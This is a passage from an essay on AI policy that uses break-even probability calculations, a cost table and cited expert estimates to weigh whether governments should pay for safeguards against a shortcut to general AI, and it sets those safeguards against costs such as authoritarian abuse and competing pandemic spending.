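Suppose a shortcut to general AI would cause a loss of $1 trillion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would prevent a quarter of that loss. The break-even probability is 1 ÷ (0.25 × 1,000), or 0.4 percent, so the government should buy the safeguard if it thinks the chance of such a shortcut is higher than that. To justify refusing, it would have to be more than 99.6 percent sure that no such shortcut will be found.

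The chance that an argument is flawed can decide whether it is safe to rely on. The careful argument in the previous section gave a 0.01 percent chance that a shortcut exists, far below the 0.4 percent threshold. Allowing for a 5 percent chance that the argument was flawed raised the total to 0.5 percent. This correction alone changes the decision if any shortcut that exists is sure to be found in time and cause the loss.

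Usually neither is certain, and p is much smaller than the chance that a route exists. The invented figures used at the start gave a 6 percent chance that somebody finds a route by 2040. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the discovery would cause the loss, p is 0.6 percent. The safeguard then prevents an average loss of 1.5 units at a cost of 1, so it is worthwhile, but not by much.

The break-even probability rises quickly when a safeguard costs more or works less often:

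| Cost | Share of the 1,000-unit loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 25% | 4% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 25% | 40% |
| 300 | 25% | Never pays |
| 20 | 1% | Never pays |

If p is 0.6 percent, only the safeguard in the top row is worth its cost. For that amount, a government could perhaps hire a team to repeat surprising results from small AI systems, and set up a way for researchers to report a dangerous method privately before publishing it. A worldwide ban on certain research would be much further down the table, because it would be expensive and, if Byrnes is right, would rarely work.

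In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, recommend a similar approach to the risks of AI that automates AI research. They warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and other large benefits, and they favor "low-regret" policies, which have little downside if the risks turn out to be overblown.

People who disagree about a probability can still support the same policy if both of their estimates are above its break-even point. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives an example on a different question. Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Both thought society needed a sensible plan. They would be more likely to disagree about a measure worth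 taking only if the chance is above 30 percent.

### Why a small probability can't justify everything

If the loss is large enough, the formula seems to justify almost any precaution. Suppose a shortcut could cause a loss of a billion units, perhaps through human extinction. A safeguard that costs 1 unit and prevents a quarter of that loss is then worthwhile if p, the chance of a shortcut, is above 1 in 250 million, and nobody could be sure that p is lower than that.

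But the same calculation requires an estimate of how well the safeguard works. If nobody knows what a cheap method would look like, it is hard to justify claiming that a particular law would prevent a quarter of the harm. The law's chance of making any difference could be one in a million, or zero.

Safeguards can also cause serious harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the current path is riskier. Suppose a safeguard is certain to cause a loss of 1 unit and has a 1 percent chance of causing a further loss of 1,000 units, for example by giving a government surveillance powers that it uses to crush its opponents. That chance adds 10 units to the safeguard's average loss. If the safeguard would prevent a quarter of a 1,000-unit loss from a shortcut, the break-even probability rises from 0.4 to 4.4 percent. Even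 a one-in-a-million chance that the safeguard would cause a loss of a billion units adds 1,000 units to its average loss.

Money spent on one danger cannot be spent on another. With p at 0.6 percent, the 1-unit safeguard prevents an average loss of 1.5 units. If the same money would prevent 5 units of loss from pandemics, a government that can afford only one should spend it on pandemics.
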